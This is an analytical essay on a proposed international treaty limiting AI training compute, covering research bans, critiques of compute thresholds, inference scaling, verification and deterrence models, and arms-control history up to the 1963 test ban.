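A ban on research is harder to verify than a limit on large training runs, because a researcher can develop an idea without a data centre. Scher and colleagues hope to make this manageable by focusing on people with the relevant skills. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Adding employees of the main chip companies would bring the total to around a million, though only a small share of them do the most important technical work.

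Inspectors could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors inside former AI laboratories. States would offer asylum to people who reported violations. Governments could help researchers find permitted work, much as an international centre founded in 1994 kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

Scher called this part of the plan one of its "big question marks" and said it was unclear whether all the methods together would be enough. He worried that the United States and China might each hide some chips and recruit a few leading scientists for a secret project. Scher and colleagues also admit that an effort to develop a new kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

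The list of approved techniques gives inspectors another chance to detect illegal research, because a developer who used a new method in a monitored run would risk exposing it. The list would not help them detect research done in runs below 10^22 FLOP or on hidden chips. How long the limit stays effective therefore depends heavily on a research ban that inspectors cannot check with much confidence.

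### When the plan would work

In 2025, Scher and colleagues believed their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if states implemented it immediately. They expected delay to weaken it, for reasons involving models, researchers and chips.

The draft assumes that nobody has yet trained a model capable of catastrophic harm. If one already existed, preventing further training would not be enough. Inspectors would also have to monitor how people used the model, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than verifying whether a developer is creating a new one. Some companies already monitor their customers for attempts to make biological weapons, but it is unclear how reliable this is, and it cannot cover people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

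Delay would also make the research ban harder to enforce if AI systems took over more of the research. Tracking several thousand scientists would then be of limited use, because a small group with enough chips might do work that once required a large staff. Scher said that inspectors would instead have to find out whether anyone was running a capable model to do AI research.

Chips would meanwhile spread to more places, and governments would have more time to conceal them. Scher suggested that a government expecting inspections in a year might build a secret data centre first. Finally, the plan assumes that frontier AI will keep needing large training runs. Scher and colleagues saw early signs that this was changing in OpenAI's "o-series" models, which gave better answers when they used more computation during inference.

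MIRI acknowledges that the political will for its draft does not exist, but argues that governments often reject a policy until a crisis, public pressure or a better understanding of the danger changes their minds. It proposes that the United States and China begin by promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while keeping track of chips at home. They would then open secure lines of communication, exchange information about their most important systems and notify each other of major training runs. Binding limits would follow joint trials of the verification methods.

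In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. It resembles part of the second stage, but it does not involve disclosing training runs or hardware. A gradual route may be the only one that governments would accept, but it conflicts with MIRI's own argument for starting early, because models would keep improving while negotiators built trust.

### Surveillance, scientific freedom and the use of force

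Scher and colleagues accept the risk that authoritarian governments could abuse a system for tracking chips and researchers, but think the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unprecedented power. To prevent abuse of the tracking system, they suggest limiting the inspectors' legal authority, publishing information about their work and dividing control between countries. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict sensitive technologies.

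This reply will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon. Those who think it is distant or impossible will see the treaty as creating real surveillance powers to prevent a speculative concentration of power. The proposed safeguards would also depend on the governments that operated the system.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that it is necessary in this case. They cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons can be secret from the moment someone thinks of it. The law's constitutionality is still uncertain. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing details of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Scher and colleagues also cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists voluntarily agreed not to perform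 certain dangerous genetic experiments.

These cases show that governments and scientists have restricted research before, but on narrower subjects. Scher himself noted that AI is mainly a private industry and that the same advances can make it more useful and more dangerous. The economic stakes are also much larger than in some earlier agreements. The market for the chemicals restricted by the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, was around $10 billion at the time. In 2025 Nvidia alone had a stock market value of about $4 trillion.

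Others might object that the draft is too permissive because it lets countries keep their chips. A government that abandoned the treaty could resume large training runs quickly, whereas rebuilding a destroyed chip industry might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues let countries keep the chips so that people could still benefit from existing AI. They would require a country leaving the treaty to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. If a country tried to build a superintelligence anyway, other states could impose sanctions, sabotage its data centres or, as a last resort, attack them. Scher and colleagues hope the threat would deter violations, but a mistaken accusation could lead to war between nuclear powers.

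Some critics would rather invest in defences against dangerous AI than restrict its development. Scher and colleagues support better defences but doubt they would be enough, because some attacks, such as those with biological weapons, may be much cheaper to carry out than to stop. The same concern applies to any released model that could help with such an attack, and their draft would leave those models in use.

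## The case that a limit on training misses the danger

Many critics of a training limit share its supporters' fears about AI but doubt that the limit would do much about them. Some say the computation used in training is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Others would rather restrict harmful uses and strengthen society's defences. Some also object on political grounds that a limit would protect whoever is ahead when it takes effect.

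Most of these critics were writing about national laws, which require a developer who crosses a threshold to report or test the model. A treaty might prohibit the model altogether, so a badly placed threshold would do more harm.

### Training computation as a measure of danger

The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called the compute thresholds in the 2023 US executive order and the EU's AI Act "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She also complained that neither the US nor the EU had explained why it chose its number.

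Her main evidence was that small models kept overtaking large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best scores of models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. Developers had removed duplicates and poor material from their training data, and had used large models to write training material for small ones. They had also connected models to search engines and other tools, which adds little or nothing to the training computation.

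These comparisons are based on parameters, but a treaty would limit training computation. By the six-FLOP rule of thumb, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes as much computation as training one with 80 billion on 1.5 trillion. Some of the small models may have improved because their developers trained them on far more text, and the computation for that would count toward the limit.

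Hooker's example from biology is harder to answer. Biological models need much less computation than general language models, so the US order set a separate reporting threshold for them at 10^23 FLOP. The model xTrimoPGLM used about six times that much, but Hooker saw no sign that such models were clearly riskier than earlier ones. If one of them were dangerous, a high general limit would miss it. The proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre would let anyone train a model with that much computation without a licence. The MIRI draft would require approval, but inspectors would have to judge the model on something other than the computation used to train it.

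Hooker recommended a threshold that adjusts each year to cover a fixed share of new models, along with an index of several measures of risk. Such a threshold might suit a law meant to examine each year's leading models, but it would fail as a treaty limit because it would rise along with the models it was supposed to hold back.

### More computation at inference

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model trained to work through a question before answering. On many tasks it does better the longer it works. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Its training almost certainly used less compute than the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024.

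The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, estimated how far extra inference could replace training. Earlier research suggested that ten times more inference often helps as much as three to ten times more pre-training. From this he took a rough rule, which counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

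If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is given 10,000 times the usual inference, the exponent rises to 24 + 0.7 × 4, or 26.8, so Ord says it might perform like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. That thousandfold increase is as large as the gap between the lowest and highest proposed prohibitions. The result depends heavily on the 0.7, which is only a rule of thumb. If the true figure were 0.5, the model would perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP.

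A single answer of this kind does not need a large site. A 10-billion-parameter model trained with just under 10^24 FLOP normally uses 2 × 10^13 FLOP to produce a thousand-token answer. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would do 10,000 times that much computation in about half a minute, or in about five minutes at a tenth of that speed.

Extra inference does not always help. Ord notes that many techniques reach a plateau that researchers take considerable time to get past, so someone who gave an old model 100,000 times the usual computation might waste most of it. But the plateaus were rising quickly when he wrote, and OpenAI had shown that its o3 model could make use of 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini. The gains are largest on long tasks and on problems whose answers can be checked objectively, such as mathematics and programming. Extra inference would probably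 help an attacker find flaws in software more than it would help one grow a pathogen, which also requires laboratory work.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, suggests that dangerous amounts of inference may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. This is plausible for work that needs many long answers. Sixteen H100s would take a year to produce a million of the half-minute answers described above, while 10,000 H100s would take about 14 hours. The argument is less reassuring when an attacker needs only a few good answers.

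Ord also sees an effect that favours supporters of a training limit. If a model is dangerous only with heavy inference, whoever downloads or steals it must pay for that inference, so such a model is less of a threat with open weights than an equally capable one that runs cheaply.

He considers lowering the threshold for models trained to benefit from long inference. Such a rule would be more complicated, and inspectors would have to decide which models it covered. Counting the inference itself would be even harder, since the same model could be above or below the limit depending on how someone used it.

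### Why computation may still be the best available measure

The supporters' strongest evidence comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It separated the effect of training computation from the effects of better methods shared across the industry and of each company's own techniques. Among the most capable models, computation accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. Training computation for the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period.

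The same study also supports Hooker. The computation needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell by a factor of 50 among major developers, and by a factor of almost 8,000 when the researchers included smaller developers. The two findings are compatible because large runs reach a new level of performance first and smaller runs reach it later. A training limit could therefore delay new capabilities while doing little to limit the spread of older ones.

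The study is limited as evidence about danger because it relies mainly on one test of general knowledge and reasoning. It also counts only training computation, so it cannot show how much a model gained from longer inference.

Even defenders of thresholds in national law do not claim that computation measures risk well. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls thresholds "one tool among many" and suggests combining them with tests of what a model can do. This defence justifies a threshold that triggers testing, because a developer whose harmless model crosses it loses only some time and money, but it does not justify a ban, under which the world would lose the model.

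Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI companies, identified by something like annual research spending. This would cover a company's small models and internal safety practices as well as its largest training runs. The approach is less suitable for a treaty between rivals, since a government could move a secret project from a company to a ministry. It would also not cover someone using a released model at home.

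### Controlling use and building defences

Some critics would focus less on how developers make a model and more on how people use it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* argues that a small model in a sensitive setting can do at least as much harm as a large general-purpose one, and that regulators should look at the proposed use and the training data.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want governments to rely mainly on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and believe drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a follow-up essay from the same institute, objects that efforts to stop dangerous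 AI from spreading depend on a single chokepoint and leave little other protection if it fails, whereas resilience puts defences in many places.

AI could supply some of those defences. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) describes models that learn what normal activity looks like and flag phishing emails, card fraud or dangerous DNA designs as they appear. It presents these models as a necessary addition to export controls, which it says cannot keep up with a technology so cheap to copy.

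Defenders need time to keep pace. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this time an "adaptation buffer". It begins when a developer first demonstrates a capability and ends when the capability becomes widely available. During that period, software companies could use the newest models to find and repair flaws before attackers had equally good models. The plan succeeds if defenders can build and distribute protection before the buffer ends.

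A training limit might give defenders less warning of dangerous capabilities. Narayanan argues in slides published by the World Bank that trying to prevent the spread of AI makes shocks more sudden. If a treaty stopped the largest runs while training methods kept getting more efficient, a dangerous capability might first appear in a small or secret run, before any large company had demonstrated it. Only an effective ban on research, which MIRI hopes for, would prevent that.

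The main reply is that some attacks may take far fewer resources than any defence against them. Scher and colleagues make this point about biological weapons. A software company can send one fix to all its customers, and an attacker who relied on the flaw has to find another. Protecting people from a new pathogen may mean making and distributing vaccines for whole populations, while the attacker has to release it only once. Warning time is much more useful against software attacks than against pathogens.

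The two sides also disagree about how fast AI will advance and spread. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. If the project's forecasters are right, adaptation buffers will be shorter and defenders may not finish preparing in time. The Knight follow-up essay concedes that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience.

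Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules on use can burden AI development as much as rules on models do, because the cost of complying deters customers. Rules on use are also hard to enforce against a government. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI at inference. Commercial providers already have the basic technology for fifteen, but the paper rates none adequate against a highly capable state running the models itself. It covers only services from major commercial providers, and these methods would have less effect on open-weight models running on private machines. A treaty that replaced a training limit with rules on use would therefore be harder to verify.

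A country can screen DNA orders or repair its software without trusting anyone else to do the same, and it can do so while a training limit is in force. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) proposes such defences as a complement to controls on development. Bernardi and colleagues expect those controls to become less feasible as the number of developers grows. But a low training limit would also stop defenders from training better models, unless the treaty made an exception.

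### Who would keep the lead

A training limit would let those who had already trained large models keep them, while barring everyone else from training their own. Narayanan warns that many proposed defences against superintelligence "require a concentration of both corporate and government power" and would leave society less resilient.

Under the MIRI draft, a country that wanted its own model, independent of American and Chinese companies, could not train one with more than 10^24 FLOP. It would have to adapt a released model or accept a smaller one. If it wanted an exception for a large medical model, either the United States or China could refuse.

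The limit would also restrict some languages more than others. Hooker notes that a model needs more computation for each language it covers, because the languages share its capacity. A country with several official languages would get less from the same 10^24 FLOP than one that needed only English.

A high limit would exclude far fewer people than a low one. MIRI puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP training run at a million dollars. If cost rises in proportion to compute, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $10 million and one of 10^27 about $1 billion. Under the proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, a university or a small state could spend several million dollars on a run without a licence. The complaint that a limit freezes the current lead is therefore much stronger against the MIRI draft.

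Any limit that applied only to training would also leave countries with many chips an advantage in running existing models. Ord expects people with more money to get better answers by paying for more inference, and the same would be true of governments. The MIRI draft lets countries keep their chips, so a country with a hundred large data centres could still get far more out of an existing model than a country with none.

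Scher and colleagues' reply, that a company in control of a superintelligence would concentrate power even more, will persuade only people who think superintelligence may be near. Mertens and colleagues' results suggest a less speculative answer. They expect developers without rapidly growing computing power to fall behind at the frontier, so most small countries would be unlikely to catch up even without a treaty. Below the frontier, however, small developers have become much more efficient, and a low limit would prevent some of what they could otherwise achieve.

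In domestic law, compute thresholds can protect smaller competitors. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after the veto of SB 1047, argues that without a threshold regulators would have to test every new model for dangerous abilities, and only the largest companies could afford that. A threshold therefore helps a start-up whose models are too small to need testing, but not one that a treaty bars from training larger models.

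States that consider a treaty unfair may also refuse to join. India has never signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it calls discriminatory because the treaty recognises only five countries as nuclear-weapon states. Prohibited training could move to a country outside an AI treaty, and the MIRI draft would allow member states to use force to stop it.

### The facts in dispute

Critics and supporters would still weigh freedom and safety differently if they agreed on the facts, but much of their argument turns on four questions that evidence could help to answer:

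- **How much inference does a dangerous task need?** If a few long answers are enough, sixteen chips and a released model may suffice. If the task needs millions, it may require a site that inspectors can find.
- **How long does a new capability stay out of reach of small training runs?** A limit that delays a danger by ten years is worth much more than one that delays it by one.
- **Which attacks can defenders prepare for in that time?** Defences may be sufficient against most cyberattacks and still fail against an engineered pathogen.
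- **Would the leaders' advantage grow without a limit?** If it would, a limit might leave weaker countries better off than they would otherwise be, even though it stopped them from catching up.

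## When an agreement that is only partly verifiable is worth signing

Governments will probably have to decide on a threshold agreement before anyone has settled these four questions. Every option leaves some risk, so they will also have to compare the agreement with the alternatives. One is no agreement, which would let each country train whatever it likes. Another is a comprehensive ban, which would also forbid small training runs and dangerous uses of public models, even though nobody could check most of them.

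### Comparing the three options

The expected harm under an agreement has three parts:

expected harm = harm from permitted activity + harm from undetected violations + cost of false confidence

The residual risk consists of permitted activity and undetected violations. False confidence adds to the harm, because a government that thinks an agreement is working better than it is may neglect its own defences or overlook cheating to preserve the agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, argues that the US government usually avoids acting on violations to protect the arms control process, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

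A government should sign if the agreement would reduce total expected harm by enough to justify the cost of inspections and the loss of useful models that developers could no longer train.

The numbers in this table are invented. In this example, AI would cause 100 units of expected harm without an agreement, 60 from large training runs and 40 from small-scale use.

| Option | Permitted activity | Undetected violations | False confidence | Total |
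|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Comprehensive ban | 0 | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Threshold agreement | 40 | 10 | 5 | 55 |

Under the threshold agreement, inspections prevent 50 of the 60 units from large runs. The comprehensive ban has the same inspections for large runs but prevents only 5 of the 40 units from small-scale use, because most people who would misuse a model ignore a rule that nobody can enforce. False confidence also does more harm under the ban, since governments believe they have dealt with a danger that continues.

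The 40 units of harm from small-scale use would occur with or without the threshold agreement, so they are not a reason to refuse it unless the agreement drives developers into unmonitored work or distracts governments from that work. In this example, having no agreement would be the better choice only if the harm from permitted activity more than doubled, from 40 units to over 85.

The answer also changes if large runs cause little of the danger. Suppose they account for only 10 of the 100 units. Equally effective inspections would then prevent about 8 units of harm, and false confidence would cancel 5 of those. The remaining 3 might not justify an international inspection system. Many of the critics who would rather control how people use AI believe the real figures are closer to these.

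A comprehensive ban could still be the best option if enough people obeyed it voluntarily. In the example, it would beat the threshold agreement if the harm from forbidden small-scale use fell below 25. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is a comprehensive ban that still has no permanent system of international inspection. The Soviet Union, one of the two countries that mattered most, ran an illegal weapons programme that became known after the Cold War, though the convention may have restrained other countries.

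### What counts as adequate verification

American supporters of nuclear treaties with the Soviet Union argued that verification had to be "adequate" or "effective", which is a lower standard than catching every violation. Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University defined "adequate" in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper they wrote for a mock Senate hearing on a treaty that limited long-range missiles and bombers. They considered verification adequate if it made timely discovery likely enough to deter a significant violation. The purpose of verification was to protect the benefits of the treaty, and no court could have forced the Soviet Union to correct a minor breach.

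The Reagan administration applied a similar standard to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In a speech preserved in the CIA file *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), Paul Nitze, the president's adviser on arms control, said the test was whether the United States would detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond.

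Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union might hide a missile, but it could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing, so they would have little military value. Only inspections anywhere, at any time, offered hope of guaranteeing that no missiles were hidden, and he did not want to give Soviet inspectors that access to American sites.

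No treaty could meet a demand to catch every violation. *The politics of verification*, a 1980s study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, points out that evidence can prove a violation but can never prove complete compliance. The demand is also useful to people who oppose a treaty for other reasons. According to the chief American negotiator at the time, President Nixon told his team to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed banning missiles with multiple warheads. The negotiator thought Nixon must have known that the Soviets would almost certainly refuse.

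Some objections to the lower standard were more substantial. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* criticized the 1979 treaty for allowing new missiles to be 5% larger than old ones, when the United States reportedly knew the old ones' size only to within about 10%. An AI treaty would have the same flaw if a prohibited run needed only 3% of a large site's computing and inspectors could measure the site's total only to within 5%.

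Nitze's reassurance about hidden missiles also applies poorly to AI, because a developer can test a secret model inside the data centre that trained it and start using it the same day. Mark Daley of Western University in Canada writes in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that, under a computation threshold, detecting a prohibited run after the developer has finished and copied the model provides "information, not a warning".

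Whether inspectors would catch a violation in time depends on the limit. At a site with 10,000 H100s, monthly visits would be enough to enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP, which would take years to reach, but could come too late for a limit of 10^24 FLOP. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors alongside the staff of laboratories and data centres, and says an unapproved run would then be about as hard to hide as a plane taking off in view of air traffic control. That seems plausible for a long run at a known site.

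### When cheating pays

Inspectors can deter a violation without being certain to catch it. The simplest version of the inspection game has one country that is deciding whether to cheat. If it cheats and escapes detection, it gains b. If inspectors catch it, it loses c. They catch it with probability q, and a country that complies gains and loses nothing. The expected value of cheating is therefore:

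(1 − q) × b − q × c

This is positive, so cheating pays, only when q is below b/(b + c).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country gains 10 from a violation that goes undetected and loses 30 if it is caught. On average, it gains from cheating if the chance of detection is below 10/40, or 25%. If the chance is 40%, it loses 6 on average, even though it would escape detection 60% of the time.

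Inspectors may also wrongly accuse a compliant country. If that happens with probability f and the country suffers the same penalty, its expected penalty is f × c. Cheating is then worthwhile whenever q is below (b + f × c)/(b + c). With a 10% chance of a false accusation, inspectors in the example would need a detection rate of 32.5% instead of 25%. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) likewise finds that more frequent false alarms make an agreement harder to sustain.

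Large violations are easier to deter because they give inspectors several chances to detect them. Milburn and Watman considered a secret Soviet attempt to develop a new missile, which would have to stay hidden through development, testing, production and deployment. Even if the United States had only a 50% chance of detecting each stage, the chance of missing all four would be about 6%. This assumes that hiding one stage does not make the next any easier to hide. That assumption could be badly wrong for a secret data centre, because a site that escaped notice during construction might also escape notice during training.

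A smaller violation has fewer stages at which inspectors could detect it. A company that diverted chips at a declared data centre would not have to buy hardware or put up a building. If it had to hide only the training run and the use of the model, it would have a 25% chance of escaping detection under the same assumptions. Someone using a downloaded model on a machine they already own may give inspectors no opportunity to detect the violation.

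### After detection

A high chance of detection does not deter cheating if the penalty is too small. In the example, if the cheat loses only 2 instead of 30 when caught, cheating is worthwhile until the chance of detection reaches 83%. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later led the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued early in the nuclear test ban debate that a potential violator has to fear consequences that outweigh its gains (*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, 1960).

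Iklé developed the argument in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961). *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) describes the two kinds of military response that Iklé distinguished. Restorative measures return the injured country to the military position it would have had without the agreement. Punitive measures go further and leave the violator worse off than if it had complied.

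Restoration is a weak deterrent because a cheat loses nothing by trying. Iklé summarised the cheat's attitude as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the formula, c is zero, so cheating is worthwhile unless detection is certain. Punishment deters better, but it also hurts the country that imposes it, which has to spend more on weapons and risk a more intense arms race. Iklé doubted that governments would keep punishing a violator, because he expected them to put other interests first. He also thought people around the world would forget violations too quickly for world opinion to help much.

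The later history of the INF Treaty supports his doubts. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) reports that on-site inspections ended in 2001, ten years after the two sides had eliminated the missiles. The State Department's annual reports for 2014 to 2017 each found Russia in violation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017). The United States had detected the violation but had not found a penalty that would make Russia comply, and it withdrew in 2019. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* similarly says that the Soviet Union developed the SS-25 missile in violation of the 1979 treaty and that American monitoring did not deter it.

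Roberts is less pessimistic than Iklé because many treaties now have permanent bodies to handle violations. An American negotiator said sanctions had helped change North Korea's nuclear decisions in the 1990s, although North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Roberts also found that countries do little about violations that do not threaten them, and that even American allies often distrust American evidence. A government that accused a rival of running a secret data centre might have to publish intelligence to be believed.

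For an AI treaty, restoration would mean the injured country resumed its own large training runs. These could take months, and the violator would already have its model. Daley therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what will follow. Penalties could begin with extra inspections or the loss of access to the other side's market.

### When one violation could be irreversible

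The standard of adequate verification assumes that a country can recover from a violation if it finds out soon enough. If a secret training run produced a superintelligence, the country might not be able to recover.

Only violations that inspectors discover before the run finishes would then count towards q. If they caught 60% of violations but half of those too late, the useful detection rate would be 30%, just enough to deter the cheat in the first example. But a government that thought a superintelligence would give it lasting power might value success at 1,000 instead of 10. With the penalty still at 30, cheating would be worthwhile unless the chance of timely detection reached 97%. The government might also doubt that the penalty would be enforced if it expected its new AI to protect it.

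Small risks also accumulate. If someone has a 1% chance each year of completing an irreversible violation, the chance that it happens at least once in thirty years is 26%. An ordinary weapons programme is different because the violator has to keep it hidden for years, and inspectors get another chance each year to find it while it still matters.

Governments can reduce the problem by setting the limit well below the size of run they consider dangerous. Suppose an irreversible violation needs 10^26 FLOP and the treaty prohibits runs above 10^24. On 10,000 H100s, a run at the limit would take three days, and the dangerous run almost ten months. Inspectors could miss the short run without disaster as long as they reliably caught the long one. This is a good argument for a low limit, though it depends on knowing roughly how much computation is dangerous.

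The need for deterrence also depends on what a government believes. A government that expects to lose control of a superintelligence gains nothing by building one secretly, so it needs little deterrence. Violations are more likely to come from a government that thinks it can stay in control.

An imperfect agreement can be worth signing even when the danger is irreversible, because countries could also build a superintelligence without an agreement. If the chance of disaster over thirty years were 50% without a treaty, one that reduced it to 26% would be well worth having. Coe and Vaynman reach a similar conclusion about weapons. If monitoring is perfect and reveals nothing else of military value, an agreement leaves the monitoring country no worse off militarily, even if that country responds slowly to a violation, because its rival would have armed anyway without the agreement. The danger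 is greatest when a government relies so heavily on imperfect monitoring that it gives up other protection.

### Why inspectors can see too much

Coe and Vaynman try to explain why countries make so few arms control agreements when arms races cost so much. Their model has two countries, one that might arm and one that monitors it. To prevent cheating, the reward for compliance, multiplied by the chance of losing it by cheating, must be at least as large as the expected benefit of cheating minus its cost. This sets a minimum for how much the monitoring country must be able to see.

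There is also a maximum level of monitoring, because inspectors who look for banned weapons may learn where the inspected country's other weapons are, how to attack them and how weak it really is. If they learn enough, the monitoring country may prefer to break the agreement and exploit what it knows. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing beyond compliance, two countries could always reach an agreement, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect.

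Iraq is their most serious example of failure. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it still obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that protected him. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. Iraq therefore had reason to refuse access even when it had no weapons to hide, but American officials took the refusal as evidence of weapons.

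The risk depends partly on the size of what inspectors have to check. In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers agreed to limit large warships. These took years to build in open shipyards, so the powers could rely on spies and newspapers to report cheating. They did not agree to limit aircraft, because the same factories made civilian and military planes, and checking the factories would have required intrusive inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how small its military stocks had become.

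The same reasoning favours controls on producing the material for nuclear bombs over controls on assembling them. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow to produce material. Assembling a bomb from existing material is a small job that a country could do quickly at any of many military bases, and inspectors would have to search those bases to rule it out.

Large data centres are comparable to warships in size, but like aircraft factories they can have both civilian and military uses. Daley notes that one cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Records of its work could show how a laboratory trains its best models or how quickly a country could mobilise computing for war, and AI tools could later extract more from those records than anyone expects today. Daley warns of a cycle in which one side restricts access because it fears spying,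 the other side becomes less certain of compliance, and domestic opponents then demand more intrusive inspections.

Better-designed inspections can check compliance while revealing fewer secrets. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place for the INF Treaty, then decided they posed too great a risk to its own secrets. The final treaty gave inspectors narrower access. At a Soviet missile factory, they could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without seeing the design of permitted ones. A network tap that reports only whether a data centre's work matches its declaration would apply the same principle, if engineers could make one that both sides trusted.

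A treaty that limits only large training runs avoids much of the conflict between verification and privacy, because inspectors don't have to search offices and homes, where they would see a great deal unrelated to the treaty.

Permitting some activity can also make cheating less valuable. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few secret weapons matter much more when nobody else has any. Similarly, a secret small model gives its owner little advantage if everyone is allowed to use comparable models, but could give its owner a monopoly under a comprehensive ban. Even so, Daley acknowledges that the country leading in AI would have no incentive to accept monitoring if it expected its lead to bring lasting and decisive power.

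## The 1963 test ban, which permitted the tests that could not be verified

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain faced the same conflict between inspection and secrecy when they tried to ban nuclear tests. They negotiated for almost five years over a ban on all tests, then settled in the summer of 1963 for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Countries could still test underground, where the United States did not think it could detect every violation without sending inspectors.

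Public demand for a ban came mainly from fear of radioactive fallout. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test called Bravo contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) cites a later US government study which tentatively concluded that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. President Kennedy also hoped that a ban would slow the spread of nuclear weapons. He feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s.

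### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Tests in the atmosphere were easy to detect from their sound waves, radio waves and debris. An underground test deep enough to trap its debris produces only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

The scientists knew of one way to tell an explosion from an earthquake, which *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. In an earthquake, it should first move down at some of them. In practice, background vibration often hid the first movement.

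They also had data from only one fully contained underground explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons. (A kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tons of TNT.) From this they estimated that 170 monitoring posts could identify 90% of underground events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the American side at 100.

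The American government lost confidence in these figures within months. New tests in Nevada suggested that the 170 posts would achieve 90% only for explosions of about 20 kilotons. In 1959 a US Air Force seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion. According to Richards and Zavales, seismologists knew by the early 1970s that the true number was about zero.

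A second technical problem was deliberate concealment. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that a bomb exploded in a large enough underground cavity would not crush the surrounding rock. The seismic signal might then be up to 300 times weaker. A White House panel thought a factor of ten more likely, which would make a 10-kiloton test look like a 1-kiloton test. Its chairman, Berkner, warned in *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* that only experiments could show how large the effect would be.

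Small chemical explosions supported the theory, though with a factor below 300. Digging the cavity was harder than the theory implied. In 1962 the United States planned a $3.2 million cavity for an explosion of just 100 tons. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting construction, even though it did not have to keep the work secret.

### Twenty inspections or three

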